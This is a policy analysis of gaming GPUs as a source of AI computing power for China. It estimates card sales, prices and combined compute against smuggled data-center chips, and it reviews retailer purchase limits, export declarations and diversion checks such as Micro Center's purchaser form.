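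| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | June 2026 | About $20,000 in China | Up to $13,250 | 1.5 |
| DGX B300 server (eight data-center GPUs) | June 2026 | About $1.1 million in China | About $400,000 | 2.8 |

The RTX 5090 has the highest ratio, but it is the weakest evidence of Chinese demand. The $8,500 appears to be a general retail price, not a black-market price in China. The reported halt in production would have raised it even if no Chinese company wanted the card, because gamers and AI users worldwide were competing for the remaining stock.

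The price of a B300 more than doubled in six months, according to Financial Times figures that Mujtaba reports. The newspaper attributed the rise to strong Chinese demand and a US crackdown on smuggling. Because a crackdown raises prices by reducing supply, demand may not have doubled, but some buyers are evidently willing to pay nearly three times the US price.

The price of the RTX PRO 6000 shows how much Chinese buyers value memory. At $20,000, it costs about $210 per gigabyte, compared with $270 for an RTX 5090 at $8,500 and $520 for a B300 server. That makes the workstation card attractive to small AI companies and explains why workshops add memory to gaming cards. The advertised 96 GB RTX 5090 would cost only about $41 per gigabyte, which is another reason to doubt it.

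### Alternatives to gaming cards

Chinese AI developers can also use smuggled data-center GPUs, licensed H200s, Chinese chips or rented computers abroad. If those options were cheap and easy to get, few serious developers would use gaming cards.

Large buyers seem to prefer data-center GPUs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Renting has been a major legal alternative to smuggling. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that gained access to 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell data-center GPUs in Indonesia. INF Tech would need more than 20,000 RTX 5090s to match the arithmetic speed of those GPUs in training, and the links between the RTX 5090s would be far slower.

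Companies and universities can also rent GPUs inside China. Exovera found a 2024 contract in which Huazhong University of Science and Technology rented NVIDIA H800s from a Beijing company. A university that can rent data-center GPUs like these for a few months at a time has less need to buy gaming cards.

Licensed H200s have probably made less difference. BIS opened a path for them in January 2026, but Mujtaba links to an earlier Wccftech report that NVIDIA expected no revenue from China despite US approval of sales. If H200s had been plentiful, black-market prices for newer chips would probably not have doubled in the first half of the year.

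Beijing favours Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's, as the alternative. These chips reduce the need for gaming cards most at large companies, which can afford to adapt their software. Mujtaba argues that even the older H200 can compete with Huawei's best chips because NVIDIA's software is better. Gaming cards run the same NVIDIA software, and a small developer can start with one card in an ordinary PC. The Urumqi plan suggests that domestic chips don't always replace gaming cards, since the developer wanted thousands of both.

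Gaming cards are therefore most useful to universities, small companies and individual developers who need a few cards and can't afford a million-dollar server. Larger organisations have better options, such as renting GPUs abroad, but renting may become harder under the November 2026 rule because Indonesia is one of the five countries it added. If the rule works, some small customers of foreign data centers may turn to rebuilt gaming cards. A company that rents thousands of Blackwell GPUs is more likely to look for Chinese chips or smuggled servers, because gaming cards are poorly suited to training on that scale.

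## Estimating the combined computing power of gaming cards

The combined computing power of gaming cards can mean the power of all the cards in existence, of those one buyer could gather, or of those that could work on one training run. On the middle estimates below, all the RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s ever sold match about 1.3 million H100s in rated speed. A determined buyer could perhaps gather a twentieth of that. The largest documented training run on gaming cards in one place used 96 cards.

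The computing power one buyer could gather is roughly the number of cards sold, multiplied by the H100-equivalents per card and by the share of cards that could end up in one place.

### Counting the cards

NVIDIA does not publish sales by model. It reports gaming revenue, but that figure combines cheap cards with expensive ones and includes laptop chips, so it is little help in counting RTX 5090s. Two better sources are a monthly survey of players' PCs by Valve, which runs the game store Steam, and shipment counts from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research.

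The RTX 5090 was in 0.18 percent of PCs in Steam's hardware survey in June 2025, according to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5090 is more popular among Steam users*. Its share was 0.36 percent in November, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*, and 0.60 percent in December, according to Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs Appear On Steam Hardware Survey*. In a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey*, a reader quotes Valve's 2026 figure of 0.73 percent for the RTX 4090 and says Steam has over 100 million users. With 100 million users, Steam would have had about 600,000 RTX 5090s at the end of 2025 and about 730,000 RTX 4090s in 2026.

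A single month's figure is unreliable. The RTX 5090's December jump would mean 240,000 new owners in one month, after about 36,000 a month since June. The RTX 5070's share also rose sharply in December, so the sample probably changed. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributed a later swing to a change in which regions took part. The survey also misses cards in servers and resellers' warehouses, the cards that matter most here, so these counts are best treated as low estimates.

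The shipment data give a higher number. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, put worldwide shipments of graphics boards at 44.8 million in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* put NVIDIA's share at 90 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If its share was similar in 2025, NVIDIA shipped about 40 million boards that year. About 5.3 percent of the desktop RTX 50 cards in Wccftech's December Steam list were RTX 5090s. If all of NVIDIA's boards had been RTX 50 cards in the same mix, about 2.1 million would have been RTX 5090s. That is probably too high, because some of the boards were older models.

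Spending on graphics boards gives a rough check on the high estimate. Jon Peddie Research (2025) valued the market at $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when companies shipped 12.0 million boards at an average of about $730 each. If 2.1 million RTX 5090s sold in a year at $2,000 each, they would have made up about 13 percent of that year's spending. That share is plausible, so it does not rule out the high estimate.

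The middle estimate for 2025 is 1.1 million RTX 5090s, about 1.9 times the low estimate and about half the high one. If sales continued at the same monthly rate until September 2026, shortly before the reported halt in production, the total would be between 1.1 million and 3.8 million, with a middle estimate of 2.0 million. The same scaling gives 0.7 to 2.6 million RTX 4090s, with a middle estimate of 1.4 million.

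### From cards to computing power

Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents by speed on dense 8-bit operations. On that measure, an RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100 and an RTX 4090 as 0.33. Both values roughly halve for training.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s sold | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 3.8 million |
| RTX 4090s sold | 0.7 million | 1.4 million | 2.6 million |
| **All cards, in H100-equivalents** | 700,000 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
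| Share one buyer could gather | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Cards gathered | 18,000 | 170,000 | 1.3 million |
| **Gathered cards, in H100-equivalents** | 7,000 | 65,000 | 490,000 |
| Cards in one training run | 96 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **One training run, in H100-equivalents** | 20 | 210 | 2,100 |

The estimate depends most on the share of cards one buyer could gather, which varies 20-fold between the low and high columns. The number of cards sold varies about 3.5-fold, and the choice between rated and training speed makes a twofold difference. The share also has the least evidence behind it. Its low value is close to what the developer of the planned Urumqi computing hub wanted, which was 12,000 RTX 4090s, or a little under 1 percent of the middle sales estimate for that card. The high value gives a stockpile of more than a million cards, which IAPS thought possible over ten years. The middle value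 is a guess between the two.

The last two rows use training speed and ignore the time cards lose exchanging data. Puro-2B used 96 cards, and 10,000 is slightly fewer than the Urumqi developer wanted. No published training run has used close to 10,000 gaming cards, so the high value may be unachievable in practice.

The table leaves out slower cards, which together have a lot of computing power. In December 2025 there were 2.8 times as many RTX 5080s as RTX 5090s on Steam. Each RTX 5080 counts as about 0.23 of an H100, so the RTX 5080s had about 1.5 times the total rated computing power of the RTX 5090s. A buyer who cannot get enough RTX 5090s can legally buy RTX 5080s instead, though each has half the memory.

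Counting every gaming PC would raise the total further but mislead, because many have too little graphics memory to hold a 32-billion-weight model even at 4 bits. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), 56 percent of PCs in the November 2026 survey had 8 or 12 gigabytes, and only 2.32 percent had 24 gigabytes.

### Comparison with smuggled data-center GPUs

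Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power, or about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, and got a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent.

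The chip models named in Epoch AI's cases are all data-center GPUs, so diverted gaming cards would come on top of its total.

Gaming cards could add to the smuggled stock, but they could not have replaced it. Matching 660,000 H100-equivalents would take about 1.6 million RTX 5090s, each counted as 0.42 of an H100. That is 1.4 times the middle estimate of the card's 2025 sales and three-quarters of the high estimate. Across Epoch AI's range, the number needed runs from 700,000 to 3.8 million. For training, the central figure rises to about 3.1 million, more than the middle estimate of all RTX 5090s ever sold.

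ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* helps to put a stockpile in proportion. It estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source of China's AI computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented or operated abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are inside China. A stockpile of gaming cards would add less than 4 percent to that on the middle estimate of 65,000 H100-equivalents, and more than a quarter, a substantial amount, on the high estimate. ChinaTalk expects its total to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, although a separate estimate based on how much computing Chinese models need produced nearly the same number.

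### The IAPS stockpiling scenarios

The IAPS study simulated what would happen if Chinese buyers set out to gather as many high-end gaming cards as they could by 2035. It predates the RTX 5090 and considered three scenarios:

| Scenario | What buyers do | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Import cards legally, in quantities small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking work and policy on gaming cards stays much the same |
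| Massive investment | Spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably respond; useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Import fewer cards legally and smuggle others | The result of tighter policy |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. Within five years, the stockpile could train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. But the stockpile would probably have at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China makes for itself.

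A fifth of ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-made chips is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 430,000 RTX 5090s. This falls between the middle and high estimates above, but it only indicates the scale because IAPS was forecasting future production.

Several of the study's assumptions have not held up equally well.

The baseline scenario assumed that buyers could legally import the best cards without provoking a reaction. With the RTX 5090D stopped and the 5090D V2 reportedly blocked, conditions are now closest to the improved enforcement scenario. Some of the pressure has come from Beijing, though IAPS expected it to come from Washington.

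IAPS thought Chinese buyers would have little lasting reason to use gaming cards if China could make enough AI chips with good software. It expected those chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. That expectation was fair, since ChinaTalk's totals work out to 0.34 H100-equivalents per Huawei Ascend 910B and 0.77 per 910C, compared with 0.42 for an RTX 5090.

The quantity of chips is the bigger problem for China. Epoch AI reports that Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-center AI chips. If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 NVIDIA B300s in 2026. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The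 middle estimate for a gaming-card stockpile equals 16 to 42 percent of that. If Huawei's production stays this low, IAPS's estimate of a "fifth or less" may be too low, even though the number of gaming cards has not grown as the more generous scenarios assumed.

Legal H200 exports to China would do more than anything else to reduce the incentive to stockpile gaming cards. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that exports at the maximum permitted level would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. A few hundred thousand gaming cards would add very little by comparison. But NVIDIA expected no revenue from these exports, so they have yet to happen on any large scale.

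The license for NVIDIA's gaming-card driver forbids use in data centers, and ordinary gaming cards fit badly into servers. IAPS expected a well-funded buyer to overcome these problems with enough engineering. The trade in cards rebuilt with server-style coolers suggests that it was right about fitting them into servers.

Evidence about demand is mixed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* reported a market rumour that NVIDIA had cut planned output of the B40, a chip for China, from 1.5–2 million to 900,000 in the second half of 2025, supposedly because Chinese AI companies were using RTX 5090s, older data-center GPUs and Chinese chips instead. RTX 5090s cannot have filled most of that gap. Replacing the missing B40s one for one would have taken 600,000 to 1.1 million cards in six months, and the middle estimate for worldwide RTX 5090 sales in all of 2025 is 1.1 million.

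A few months earlier, some Chinese data centers had more cards than they could use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported that they were selling 48-gigabyte versions for about $2,735 to $5,470 to help repay their loans. A simulation in which buyers gather as many cards as possible does not account for owners who later sell.

### The cost advantage has mostly gone

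At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 still had the three- to sixfold advantage in theoretical performance per dollar that IAPS found. A server with eight B300s costs about $400,000 in the United States and is equivalent to about 20 H100s, or about $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The RTX 5090 cost about a quarter as much, at about $4,800 per H100-equivalent.

By October 2026, an RTX 5090 usually cost more than $7,000, and one special edition cost $11,229, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026). At $7,000 per card, the cards for one H100-equivalent cost $16,700, which eliminates most of the cost advantage even before adding servers and electricity.

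Those other costs fall more heavily on gaming cards. RTX 5090s draw nearly 1,400 watts per H100-equivalent, twice as much as an H100. The table assumes that:

- each gaming card needs $1,500 worth of server around it
- the hardware runs at full power for four years
- electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour
- space and cooling cost $150 a month per kilowatt
- the B300 server uses as much power per H100-equivalent as an H100, though newer chips should need somewhat less

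| Cost per H100-equivalent over four years | RTX 5090 at $1,999 | RTX 5090 at $7,000 | B300 server at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | $4,800 | $16,700 | $20,000 |
| Rest of the server | $3,600 | $3,600 | Included |
| Electricity | $3,800 | $3,800 | $2,000 |
| Space and cooling | $9,900 | $9,900 | $5,000 |
| Total | $22,100 | $34,000 | $27,000 |

At the launch price, these costs shrink the gaming card's advantage from about fourfold to 1.2-fold. At the October 2026 price, the gaming cards cost about a quarter more than the B300 server. In training, the RTX 5090 delivers half its rated speed, so the gaming cards cost 2.5 times as much as the server, before counting the time lost to slow links.

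The charge for space is the least certain assumption. A university with a spare room may pay nothing for it, and Chinese data centers may charge less than assumed here. Without that charge, RTX 5090s bought at $7,000 each cost only about 10 percent more than the B300 server for the same rated speed. At their launch price, they would have cost little more than half as much as the server. The conclusion that gaming cards have lost their old advantage therefore depends mainly on the price of the card.

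Prices are different in China, where a B300 server costs about $1.1 million. Peddie mentions full RTX 5090s on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site, at 91,999 yuan, or about $13,000. On the same assumptions, gaming cards come to about $49,000 per H100-equivalent and the server to $62,000. A buyer in China might still save about a fifth by choosing gaming cards over the server to run models, but would pay over 50 percent more to train them. However, one price on one site is weak evidence, and the black-market price of servers has been changing quickly.

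Gaming cards also now offer less memory per dollar. At launch, an RTX 5090 cost $62 per gigabyte of graphics memory. At $7,000, it costs $219 per gigabyte, more than the $174 that an American buyer pays with a B300 server. The cards' remaining advantage is their low minimum purchase, since a small laboratory can buy one card for $7,000 without having to spend $400,000 on a whole server.

### What the memory shortage did to supply

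AI companies' demand for memory is a major reason for these prices. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, explains that AI data centers have taken up a growing share of memory manufacturing capacity. Makers of graphics boards have to compete for what is left and eventually pass the cost on to buyers.

Shipments of graphics boards fell from 12.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 11.5 million in the fourth, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026). They recovered to 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 because gamers and PC makers bought early to get ahead of price rises. In the third quarter they dropped 9.9 percent to 11.2 million, whereas over the previous ten years they had grown by an average of 13.6 percent in that quarter.

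Shipments of data-center GPU boards rose 29 percent in the same quarter. If data-center shipments keep rising while gaming shipments fall, gaming cards will make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power, even if every owner keeps their cards.

The shortage probably affects the RTX 5090 more than most gaming cards because it needs so much memory. NVIDIA could use the memory from one RTX 5090 to equip two RTX 5080s, which would have a slightly higher combined rated speed than the RTX 5090. That may be one reason for the reported halt in production, but an equally plausible explanation is that NVIDIA wants to use its best chips in more expensive products, such as the RTX PRO 6000.

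Peddie now expects shipments to fall 9.1 percent a year from 2025, to 33.6 million boards in 2028. This forecast deserves limited trust because the same firm expected a decline of only 0.7 percent a year through 2029 in December 2025, and because memory prices could fall again as manufacturers build new factories.

While supply stays tight, anyone building a large stockpile has to outbid gamers and other AI users for existing cards. The 1.6 million RTX 5090s needed to match Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate would cost about $11 billion at $7,000 each. That is more than the world spent on graphics boards in the third quarter of 2025, and such a purchase would push the price far higher.

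## Checking bulk purchases at distributors and shops

A shop can check who is buying one graphics card, but it cannot tell whether many other customers are buying for the same person. Shops introduced most purchase limits to stop scalpers, who buy scarce products to resell at a profit, and these limits do little against an organised buyer. Distributors and board partners see much larger orders, but US law requires little of them beyond refusing sales that they know will lead to illegal exports.

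### What each seller can see

Board partners sell most of their cards to distributors, which supply shops and PC builders. Owners later resell cards to one another.

| Seller | What it can see | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | How many chips each board partner buys | Whether a partner's chip orders match its sales in permitted regions |
| Board partner | Each card's serial number and the distributor that received it | Which distributor handled a card that turns up in China |
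| Distributor | The size of each reseller's orders | Whether the reseller has real premises and customers |
| Shop | One buyer at a time | The buyer's identity and earlier purchases |
| PC builder | Cards bought and PCs sold | Whether the two numbers match |
| Second-hand seller | A name and a delivery address, at most | Very little |

The board partner MSI has shown it can trace its cards to some extent. After a photograph on Reddit appeared to show pallets of its RTX 5090s in China, MSI denied selling the card there. According to HotHardware's *MSI Denies Involvement In Smuggling Pallets Of GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs*, MSI said it had found from serial-number records that such cards came mainly from overseas retail markets, through unauthorised distributors and resellers. HotHardware saw little reason to doubt this, since the RTX 5090 sells easily without smuggling.

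MSI's explanation is plausible, but "retail markets" may not mean shops. Overclock3D's *MSI denies involvement in HUGE Chinese RTX 5090 imports* reports that the picture appears to show hundreds of cards. Someone could collect that many from individual shoppers, but it would be much easier to buy them from a distributor or a large reseller before they reached a shop. MSI should be able to tell from its records which distributor received the cards, but it did not name one.

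Serial numbers also have limits as evidence. TechSpot's *Nvidia rejects RTX 5090 warranty claim because the card's serial number faded* (2026) describes an owner whose printed number was unreadable. When a Chinese workshop moves a processor to a new circuit board, the original label stays on the old card. Investigators therefore have the best chance of tracing a diverted card before a workshop rebuilds it.

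### What US law requires of sellers

A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a shop needs no license to sell an RTX 5090 to a customer in person, and export law does not require it to ask for identification. Whoever sends the card abroad must get any license the destination requires, and a distributor cannot rely on License Exception NAC instead.

A seller breaks the law if it completes a sale knowing that the buyer will export the card illegally. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to look at the evidence. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* calls this "self-blinding" and warns that violations can bring civil or criminal penalties.

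In May 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which covers controlled chips and products that contain them. The guidance lists warning signs in customers' behaviour and checks that sellers can make, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the warning signs are examples and supplement BIS's older "Know Your Customer" guidance.

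The guidance covers chips in category 3A090.a and related products, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. That includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5080, so the guidance gives a distributor no reason to question an order for a thousand RTX 5080s.

BIS's older warning signs suit distributors better than shops. They include a customer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. A distributor can ask a new reseller about all of these. A shop assistant can't learn much by asking gamers what business they are in, although an online shop could notice that it was sending cards to a freight forwarder.

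Enforcement gives sellers little reason to do more than the minimum checks on buyers. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate strong signs of diversion. Without that threat, a distributor that questions a buyer closely mainly risks losing the order to a less careful competitor.

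### Purchase limits meant to stop scalpers

Shops have experimented with purchase limits since the graphics-card shortage of 2021. Micro Center, a US chain of computer shops, chose buyers by lottery and let each customer buy only one card every 30 days. After supply improved, the chain ended the lottery in March 2022 and the 30-day limit a month later, according to its forum administrator JS_MC (2022).

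Micro Center brought back stricter terms for the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 in January 2025. In *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs*, the administrator JS_MC (2025) said that customers could buy one card each on launch day, only in person, and that people at the front of the line would get vouchers. The announcement did not define "customer". When someone asked in *What is a 'customer' according to Micro Center?* whether a married couple could buy two cards, another forum user replied that the limit was probably one per household.

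In early 2025, NVIDIA also ran a scheme called Verified Priority Access, which invited selected American users of its software to buy one own-brand card each. This is harder to cheat than a line outside a shop, because a scalper can't quickly create an account with a long record of playing games. But the scheme covered only a small part of the market, since board partners make most cards.

Micro Center's limit did not stop repeat buyers. In *I Need To Vent...Please MC Help Us*, a customer complained of arriving five hours before opening on three occasions and finding the same four people ahead in line each time. Another man photographed his voucher and advertised it for sale before entering the shop, and the customer believed it was his fifth RTX 5090. This is one frustrated person's account, but it shows a predictable weakness in limits that apply only to one day or one visit, which slow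 determined buyers without stopping them.

Some shops in Japan tried to keep cards in the country. TechSpot reported in spring 2025 that a shop in Osaka had put up a sign in Chinese saying it would not sell the RTX 5090 or RTX 5080 for use abroad. Shops had earlier refused tourists the usual tax exemption, but prices in China were high enough for resellers to profit anyway. The Osaka shop probably wanted to save scarce stock for local customers. US export law can't explain its policy, because the RTX 5080 was legal to sell in China. TechSpot also noted that a local resident could still buy a card and hand it to a tourist.

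### NVIDIA's checks on customers in Asia

In July 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that NVIDIA had cut its list of approved buyers to reduce smuggling. After pressure from Washington, the company had sent inspectors to customers and phoned them to check that their businesses were genuine.

Morales said the measure was aimed at smuggling of AI chips, a term that usually means data-center GPUs. Gaming cards reach buyers through board partners and distributors, so NVIDIA could cut its list of direct customers without affecting gaming card sales. The safest assumption is that the cut does not cover gaming cards until NVIDIA or a distributor says otherwise.

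Inspections would still work for bulk buyers. An inspector can visit a reseller that orders 2,000 RTX 5090s and check whether it has a warehouse, staff and customers, but can't do the same for 2,000 people who each buy one.

### Micro Center's export declaration

At the end of September 2026, a Micro Center store in Tustin, California, began requiring RTX 5090 buyers to sign an "advanced computing product purchaser declaration". A customer who had bought a complete PC containing the card posted the form on Reddit, and the store manager said the process was two days old. Niederste-Berg reported in *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* that the requirement covers cards sold separately and complete PCs.

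The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026) lists what buyers have to provide:

- their legal name, address, phone number and email address
- government-issued photo ID
- the name of the actual user, if that is someone else
- the place of installation and the intended use, in that case

Micro Center requires photo ID and a signed no-export pledge, according to Morales (2026), whose headline also mentions disclosure of the installation site. TechSpot adds that the store scanned a customer's driver's license. Buyers declare that the product is for their own personal or business use in the United States, or that they have correctly named the person who will use it. They also promise that it will not leave the country for any destination or reason.

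That promise is stricter than the law. US rules let an owner send an RTX 5090 to most countries without a license, so someone who moves to Germany and takes their PC along would break the promise but not export law. But the promise is narrower than some headlines suggested. The quoted wording only rules out resale that causes the product to leave the United States, so a buyer can apparently still sell the card to a neighbour, although 凤凰网 described the promise as a ban on resale.

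The declaration seems to be Micro Center's own policy. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) concluded that the declaration follows federal guidance on diversion but that the government does not appear to require it. A Reddit user recalled filling in a longer form at another retailer in 2025, so Micro Center may not have been the first retailer to use one.

#### Whether Micro Center records serial numbers

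According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026), the manager said the hardware was traceable by serial number. But 凤凰网 and Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo concordando em não exportar* (2026) both reported that the form does not record a serial number.

These accounts are compatible. Reporters could see the form in the customer's photograph, so there is little doubt that it has no space for a serial number, but the manager may have been referring to the sales record. Many shops scan the serial numbers of expensive parts at the till so that nobody can return a different item, and that record would link the number to the buyer through the receipt. Micro Center can therefore probably match a declaration to a serial number. It had not confirmed this or replied to Tom's Hardware when Jornal 24 Horas relayed the story.

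A buyer's signed promise cannot connect a card found in Shenzhen to the person who bought it in California unless it includes the card's serial number. With the number, MSI or another board partner could name the distributor that received the card. If the distributor had recorded which shop it supplied, the shop could then name the buyer.

#### What the signature changes

The manager also reportedly said that buyers take on criminal liability. Anyone who knowingly exports an RTX 5090 to China without the required license already risks prosecution, whether or not they have signed anything. Prosecutors have to show that the violation was willful, so the main legal value of a signed declaration may be that it makes it hard for a buyer to claim ignorance of the restriction.

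Asking buyers where the GPUs will be installed also gives Micro Center some protection, because the chain can show that it asked. But a shop that collects this information has to act on it. If twenty buyers name the same office, Micro Center would find it hard to argue later that it had noticed nothing.

#### How buyers reacted

TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* found that some buyers welcomed the policy because it might deter scalpers, while others called it annoying or pointless. The supporters mostly wanted more cards in stock, which is a different aim from keeping cards out of China.

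TechSpot was sceptical and asked what would happen if an owner sold the PC years later and the next owner exported it, or if a thief stole it and exported it. The first owner would probably face little legal risk in either case, since they wouldn't have known about the export. They might still have to answer an investigator's questions, which is a reason to keep a record of the sale.

Two Reddit users also claimed that Micro Center refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If that is a company rule, it is much stricter than the declaration, but two comments are weak evidence for it.

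### How many buyers a limit requires

The effect of a purchase limit depends on how many cards the buyer wants. Eight cards fill one server, 1,000 would make a large cluster, and 100,000 would be a national stockpile. The table uses the October 2026 price of $7,000 a card and assumes that a stand-in, who buys for someone else, earns $200 a card. It compares each number of cards with worldwide RTX 5090 sales in 2025, which averaged about 100,000 a month by the middle estimate.

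| | 8 cards | 1,000 cards | 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers needed if each may ever buy one | 8 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Buyers needed over a year if each may buy one every 30 days | 1 | 84 | 8,334 |
| Cost of the cards | $56,000 | $7 million | $700 million |
| Payments to stand-ins | $1,600 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Share of one month's worldwide sales | 0.008% | 1% | 100% |

Paying stand-ins to buy the cards adds only about 3 percent to the cost. At the price in the one Chinese listing, about $13,000 for an RTX 5090, a reseller would be left with $6,000 a card before shipping, so the fee would not deter resellers. Recruiting people is harder, particularly if each has to show ID and sign a promise they know is false.

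Checks on bulk purchases miss eight colleagues who each buy one card for the group. Even a perfectly enforced lifetime limit of one card per person would not stop them, and shops have no good reason to suspect any of the buyers.

Only someone who can compare sales across shops could detect a purchase of 1,000 cards spread among them. Tech4Gamers' *Many Micro Center Stores Got Less Than 5 RTX 5090 Units* reported that some stores had only four of the cards at launch. Suppose a chain has 30 stores and each receives four a week. The chain would sell 6,240 cards in a year, and an organised group could collect 1,000 in that time by buying about one from each store every 11 days. No cashier would notice, but the chain's head office might if the buyers shared addresses or payment cards. If the group spread its purchases over several chains, each would see even less, because the chains have no shared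 record of sales.

A buyer who wanted 100,000 cards could not practically get them from shops, because that chain would need 16 years to sell so many. The buyer would have to go to distributors in several countries, and would be taking as many cards as the world bought in an average month of 2025. Board partners and NVIDIA would almost certainly notice the demand, though they might not know who was behind it.

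Purchase limits are therefore most useful against a reseller who wants a few dozen or a few hundred cards and has few people to help buy them. They do almost nothing to stop a laboratory that wants eight cards, and someone building a stockpile would try to avoid shops.

### Weaknesses and costs

The simplest weakness of these checks is resale. A buyer can sign a declaration truthfully, sell the card two months later and never learn where it went. The shop has no control over that sale, and registering every later owner would be excessive for a product that people routinely sell when they upgrade. Diverted cards may lose their warranty, as MSI says its own do, but that matters less to a data center, which can keep spares more easily than a gamer can.

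Shops that limit purchases of separate cards but not complete PCs leave buyers another, often cheaper, way to get the same chips. By October 2026, a whole PC with an RTX 5090 often cost less than the card alone, according to TechSpot, so Micro Center was right to include PCs in its limit. PC builders are also difficult to screen because they normally buy cards in bulk. If a builder orders 500 cards, a distributor would have to compare the builder's purchases with the number of PCs it has sold.

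A purchase limit in American shops has no effect on sellers abroad. US re-export rules cover the RTX 5090 in many other countries, but BIS has few people to enforce them. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. They also found that most Chinese sellers interviewed by journalists worked with several distributors and used shell companies overseas. Those sellers handled mainly data-center GPUs, but MSI's account suggests that gaming cards also move through intermediaries outside the United States.

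Honest buyers bear most of the inconvenience. A small laboratory that wants eight cards may have to send eight employees or persuade a manager to make an exception. If the reported lifetime limit is real, the laboratory could not return to buy more a year later. But the declaration lets employees name the laboratory as the actual user, so they don't have to lie about who the cards are for.

Identity rules can also exclude legitimate buyers. During the 2021 shortage, a foreign student wrote on Micro Center's forum that its Brooklyn store had rejected a passport and a foreign driver's license. The chain confirmed that it accepted only ID issued by a US state. The 2026 declaration calls for government-issued photo ID, which may include passports, but shops could interpret that differently.

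Then there is the information itself. A list of names, home addresses and $7,000 graphics cards would be useful to burglars if it leaked.

In the forum thread *What info is saved from state ID for new graphic cards?*, a user called prom asked Micro Center what it kept from scanned IDs, and the chain referred the user to its general privacy policy. A shop that wants buyers to accept ID checks should tell them how long it keeps the data and who can see it.

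### What limits on pseudoephedrine achieved

The United States has a similar control on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals can turn into methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has required shops to keep it behind the counter, check photo ID and record each sale. A customer may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Many states also linked pharmacies' records electronically, so a shop could refuse someone who had already reached the limit elsewhere.

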